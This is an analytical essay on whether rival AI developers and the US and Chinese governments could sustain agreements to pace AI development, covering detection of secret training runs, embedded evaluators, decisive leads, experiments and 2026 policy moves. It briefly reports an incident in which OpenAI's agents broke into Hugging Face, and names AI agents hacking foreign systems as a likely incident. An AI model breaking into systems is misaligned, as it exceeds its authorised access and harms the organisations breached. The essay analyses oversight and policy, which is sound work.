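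One of these firms might stop first only if detection becomes much faster, with an average delay below about 0.56. With a delay of 0.5, the probability that two rational firms race for ever could still be as high as 90 percent at 8.3 percent trust, but no higher than 12 percent at 20 percent trust.

The trust levels in this example are low because it assumes an extreme hazard of 1. If the hazard were 0.6, then at an average delay of 2 both firms would race for ever unless trust was above 38 percent, compared with 8.7 percent in the table. The example also assumes that firms cannot restart development. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if they could, the threat to do so might support an earlier stop. Real developers can pause and resume, so the harm from faster detection should worry them most when they agree to halt on a fixed date. A penalty for missing the date would help, because it would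 restore the disadvantage of waiting that faster detection removes.

### What rivals can see now

AI developers see each other's released models almost immediately, but these lag behind the models they use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests just before release come too late, since some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rival that judged a developer's speed from its releases would learn of its progress just as late. The delay is hard to estimate because companies do not regularly publish when they first had a model working.

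In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published rarely disclosed internal measurements of how well the company's models predict unfamiliar data after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. He conceded that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The measure is log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measures, and to exceed a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in monitoring their systems.

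The measure has serious gaps as a way to detect racing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A developer could therefore race in those stages without changing its score much. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which split text into units differently and train on different data. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, so outsiders cannot check its figures, and Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other laboratories.

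Computing capacity is easier to observe. Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and its owner has to arrange a power supply long before it opens. From outside, though, a data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that serves customers. Counting chips would also miss improvements in how developers use them. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, who argues that such efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

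Verification proposals are meant to show what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips should occasionally store a trace of the model they are training. Inspectors would then check the traces from a sample of chips against the training runs the developer had declared. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 100 chips would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. With a new sample every month, the run would have only about a 5 percent chance of going undetected for three months. That would bring the detection lag close to the one in the top row of the first table, but only if the inspectors could recognize the traces and the developer had no hidden chips. Hidden chips are probably the harder problem between states.

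### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The quickest way to see a company's internal AI model is to have somebody inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within a laboratory could shorten or eliminate the lag in their model. Two leading American developers began to admit such evaluators in late 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and internal tools. They can publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

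OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Pachocki's measure does not cover this later stage of training.

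Evaluators get narrower access at OpenAI, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research will have four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information from it on technical, security or intellectual property grounds and will choose which staff Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both judge that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. If evaluators are there only some of the time, a developer could also race between visits.

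Even a permanent team of evaluators would not automatically warn a competitor, because its job is to judge whether models and safeguards are safe, not to police an agreed pace. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. A rival would need those details to see that Anthropic was speeding up. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both gave it a mandate and OpenAI gave it enough access, it could in principle assure each company that the other was keeping to an agreement, without passing on any secrets.

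Evaluators also need time to understand what they see. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They were investigating a known incident, and finding a secret training run could well take longer.

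### How long a breach needs

Premise 5 depends on whether a breach is answered before it produces a decisive lead. There is no reliable public measurement of how long either takes.

An evaluator with full and continuous access might notice a large undeclared training run within weeks. Without such an evaluator, a rival may not find out until a model is released. The rival then needs time to respond. A developer with spare chips could speed up quickly, while one that had to build a data centre first might need a year or more. In that case, a round could last more than a year even with quarterly inspections, close to the 16-month limit in the toy model. Some responses would be faster than joining the race. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

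How much a breach gains depends on whether progress speeds up during it. If the safe pace is half of full speed, six months of secret racing give a developer a lead of only six months' progress at the safe pace. But AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves. If this doubled the speed of progress every three months, a year of secret racing would yield 15 times as much progress as its first three months, compared with four times as much at a steady speed. Early detection would then matter far more, and a late response might achieve nothing.

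Pachocki expects something like this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* quotes his warning that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". This is a forecast, and OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing investment, only partly to automation. If he is right, a detection lag that would be harmless today could be too long within a year or two.

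The premise therefore looks weakest for rivals like Anthropic and OpenAI, which already let in some of the same evaluators and could agree to share the evaluators' findings. It is harder to dismiss for the United States and China, because these arrangements don't let either government see inside the other country's laboratories.

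## Whether an AI lead would be decisive, and whether the players act as if it would

An unanswered breach does permanent harm only if the other side can never catch up. Whether a lead in AI could be permanent depends on the technology and on how the side that is behind can still retaliate. But governments and firms act on what they expect, so a mistaken belief that the next lead will be permanent gives them as much reason to race as a correct one.

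### What a lead would have to achieve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". In an early 2025 forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that advocates of racing usually mean the same thing but use other words. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

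Mateusz separates two claims that these advocates tend to treat as one. One is that an AI system powerful enough to give a state this advantage is possible in principle. The other is that the United States could build one under present conditions, soon enough to justify the expense. The case for racing depends on the second claim, and on the effort still being worthwhile after China had responded.

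A lead can remove the threat of retaliation without giving the leader world domination. If B can no longer make A regret breaking a pact, A's lead is decisive for that pact, even if B keeps its government, territory and army.

### How a small lead could grow

The usual argument for a decisive lead starts with AI systems taking over AI research. A developer whose systems matched its best researchers could run many copies of them at high speed, and each generation could build a better one. The leader would then turn this advantage into power over its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect to follow: attacks no other state could resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

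If progress compounds in this way, a small lead today is a poor guide to the lead next year. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. But suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the leader completes its first after 12 months, its second after 18 and its third after 21. With the same six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable as its rival after 18 months, 2.8 times as capable after 21 and nearly five times as capable after 22.5.

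Such acceleration has to end eventually, because research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments. The rival would reach the same limit six months after the leader. The lead would be decisive only if the leader could use those six months to stop the rival from reaching that limit or to make it powerless once it did.

Leads were small in 2026, at least among the top American developers. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53 (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). By the end of the month, two newer Anthropic models had scored 58 and 56. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for an open-weight model, which anybody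 can download and run.

The evidence on acceleration is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Yet the research group Epoch AI reported the same month that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI capabilities, had risen at about 14 points a year since September 2024. So automation was growing much faster than any visible effect on progress. That doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because the models released by September came from research done months earlier, when AI was doing much less of the work.

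### What the loser could still do

James Fearon bases his case against a decisive AI lead on nuclear weapons. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or by providing an almost perfect defence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Nobody can rehearse the thousands of steps involved under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system couldn't give its owner a reliable estimate of the strike's chance of success. The defender can also use decoys to make the task harder. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle bombs across the border or launch them from the sea near a port.

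Fearon thinks nuclear weapons have turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, where the result depends on who will run the greater risk. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. Even explosive growth would not let a state use its wealth to gain control of a nuclear-armed rival.

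He sees no obvious defence, however, if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also allows that a state that could find every flaw in its own systems while disabling its enemy's military communications might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while.

A government might threaten nuclear war to prevent its own overthrow, but would hardly do so to stop a rival from breaking a pacing agreement by starting a large training run. Nuclear weapons are therefore more useful for limiting what a winner can take than for punishing a breach. In the toy model of a decisive lead, a smaller prize lets cooperation survive a higher chance of outright victory, and a milder defeat means each side needs less confidence in the other to cooperate.

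None of this protects firms. A developer that falls far behind can lose its customers, staff and investors. It has no arsenal, so it would have to rely on governments, courts or competition authorities to stop the winner from shutting it out.

States are also slow to put inventions to use. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller assumes that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. A six-month lead in research could run out long before a state had turned it into weapons. Cyberattacks might be an exception because they need no factories.

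The side behind can meanwhile learn from the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, expecting to use the technology better. It would put its effort into espionage instead of sabotage. But a stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending American restrictions on chip exports.

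Mateusz adds that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Those wars show that power does not guarantee control without greater losses than the stronger side will accept. They are less helpful for judging whether a weaker side could make the winner regret having raced, which is all deterrence requires.

### The American nuclear monopoly

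The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. Few states have had so clear a lead in so powerful a technology. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt that the bombs worked.

The American nuclear monopoly did not end the contest. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin, and the Americans and their allies responded with an airlift, not a nuclear attack. For much of the monopoly the United States had few bombs, the Soviet army could have overrun large parts of western Europe in retaliation, and American leaders did not want another world war. Spies inside the Manhattan Project also helped Soviet scientists, whose first bomb closely followed an American design.

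In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan, but wanted to keep its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. If the leader in AI offered to limit the pace of development from everyone's current position, its rivals might similarly want it to give up its lead first.

AI could differ from the bomb in ways that make a lead more decisive. AI systems may help to design their successors, which atomic bombs did not, so a leader could pull further ahead while its rival tried to catch up. A leader might also be more willing to act if AI made it possible to disable a rival's weapons or laboratories without killing anyone. The United States could have used its atomic monopoly only by killing enormous numbers of people.

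Theft would erode an AI lead faster than it eroded the American nuclear monopoly. Soviet scientists had stolen plans for the bomb but still needed uranium, reactors and several years of work. A rival with enough chips could start using a stolen AI model almost at once. The nuclear monopoly shows that a country can be the only one with the world's most powerful weapon and still lack a decisive lead, but it is a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last.

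### When the belief is wrong

In the toy model, a false belief that a lead could be decisive is enough to cause a race. Suppose no lead would be decisive, but A thinks racing gives it a 15 percent chance of a decisive lead worth 21 points a round. With δ at 0.9, A expects 41 points from defecting and 30 from cooperating, so it defects. B then retaliates, and A ends up with 14. B's correct view of the technology doesn't help it much, since B gets 9 points if it doesn't expect the defection and 10 if it expects it and races too.

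An unfounded suspicion about the other side does less damage in this example. If A knows that no lead is decisive but fears that B thinks otherwise, trying to cooperate risks only one point. A should therefore race only if it is more than about 94 percent sure that B will. Governments might reduce the danger of a race more by finding out what AI can do in war than by assuring each other of their good intentions.

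The belief that an AI lead would be decisive has influential supporters in the United States. Mateusz reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. He also summarizes criticism by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who says the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI for decisive advantage. Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had taken no clear position and seemed more interested in particular uses of AI. If that was right, an American crash programme intended to win a race with China might have started that race.

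Analysts draw different lessons from the importance of beliefs. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. Their disagreement depends partly on whether competitors would stay open as they accelerated, since fearful rivals have good reasons to hide both their progress and their weaknesses.

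In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons. If this worked, a rival's lead would be less likely to be decisive, and both sides would have less reason to fear coming second. The strategy could backfire if China took American preparations as a sign that the United States expected to fight.

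### A race in the laboratory

The experiment in Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, let one player pull ahead of the other, which ordinary experiments on repeated dilemmas do not. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company racing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10,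 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. The players also earned points in every round:

| Points per round | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Unsafe is better for A whatever B does, just as defecting is in a prisoner's dilemma. But a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two players who both choose Unsafe get 2 points each, more than the 1 point each they would get if both chose Safe. The only reason to choose Safe is the possible setback at the end.

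That reason can be strong over a whole race. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple plans and find that at 60 percent, always choosing Unsafe is still an equilibrium, although both players would do much better by always choosing Safe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy the other's last move.

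The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent, and those who were more cautious in a separate test of risk attitudes did not play the race more safely.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made after the first round. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last choice. When a player had chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

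The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This effect was barely significant in one version of the statistical model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on everything that came before it, so these patterns don't establish causes.

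Participants in the experiment seem to have kept reacting to each other's last move even when almost all the money lay in a single final prize. That is encouraging for conditional cooperation, but the same habit makes unsafe play spread once somebody starts it. The experiment can't show whether fear of a shared disaster would stop that spread, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

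### Role-playing the race

Role-playing games let players do more of what real rivals might do, including spying, signing treaties and going to war. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play governments and technology companies, usually from the United States and China. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

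In these games, more than one team often developed the most advanced kind of AI on the final turn. Occasionally a team won earlier by using cyber power to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Cyber power mattered more because it let the side behind in research steal the leader's work. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

Players agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. The more effort the parties had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was complying. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated.

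These results are not a reliable guide to how often the same things would happen in the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed and refereed the game, then reported their own impressions, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules let states win by accumulating power. The game also has a final turn, so some late cheating may reflect the familiar collapse of cooperation in games with a known end. Still, at least 39 sessions included people with expert knowledge of AI, and many of these players treated an approaching breakthrough as the last round.

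### What the companies did in 2026

A company's promise to be careful may bind it whatever its rivals do, depend on what they do, or merely express a wish. Only the second kind is a conditional strategy.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

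The old pledge resembled Always Cooperate, since Anthropic would have had to stop even if everyone else kept racing. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses depends on its own position in the race, not on its rivals' behaviour. If two evenly matched companies both adopted this policy, neither would pause, even if the other was willing to. A grim-trigger player in that position would cooperate. The change suggests that Anthropic thinks losing ground would be harmful, but an ordinary fear of losing customers could explain it just as well as a belief that a lead would be decisive.

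On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace themselves and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026).

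Altman's promise comes closest to a conditional move in this exchange. Anthropic went first and OpenAI followed, although OpenAI gave its evaluators narrower access. Musk's remark didn't commit him to anything. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments concern inspection, not speed. They would support a pacing agreement only if the companies also agreed on a pace and on how each would respond if the other exceeded it.

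Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different view. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied there was no need for the whole industry to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company gives up more by delaying a model than by endorsing a slowdown, so the delay is better evidence that Meta takes some risks seriously. But Meta was responding to concerns about its own model, so the delay gives other companies no reason to expect that Meta would slow down if they did.

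On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI and urging researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The essay was also a statement that did not bind the company.

Like the unenforceable chat in the laboratory, such statements could still help these executives slow down if they are in a stag hunt. But even sincere statements may change nothing if a decisive lead has again made it tempting to race.

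### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but so far mostly about accidents and military use, not the pace of development. At the end of September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The two governments' announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Each government agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

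That channel could become a conditional arrangement if each side shared warnings as long as the other did. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country.

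On 10 November, Bessent said the United States also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Common tests could help each government learn how dangerous the other considers the technology, but they would not show how fast the other is developing it.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, regardless of competition between the two countries. According to VOA, none of the written statements from the meeting include this agreement. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi would also create some common safety mechanisms. For now these are statements too, because neither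 side can easily accuse the other of breaking the terms when none have been published.

The United States was also tightening its restrictions on AI chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips or to rent computing power in foreign data centres that use them. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump called past exports of advanced chips destructive because they had let other countries catch up. He said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed it with his advisers.

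These measures directly affect China's speed, but they are not a conditional strategy unless Washington offers to relax them in return for something. If it did, they could work as an immediate penalty for a breach. As a permanent policy, they give China no incentive to hold back, because China is subject to them whatever it does.

Neither government acts quite as if the next lead would be decisive. The Straits Times reports that the United States still lets Nvidia sell China its second-tier H200 chip under licence. A government that expected a decisive contest within a year or two would be unlikely to help its opponent compete, unless it valued the money or other trade concessions more. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of these chips because they are trying to develop their own. That effort makes most sense if Beijing expects many more rounds, although it may instead fear that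 Washington will cut off the supply.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which in his view makes cooperation harder. This belief also means China does not think it has lost the ability to retaliate. Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, a fourth meeting is expected in Miami in December. The two leaders therefore have regular opportunities to answer each other's moves, even if they have not yet agreed on what would count as a breach.
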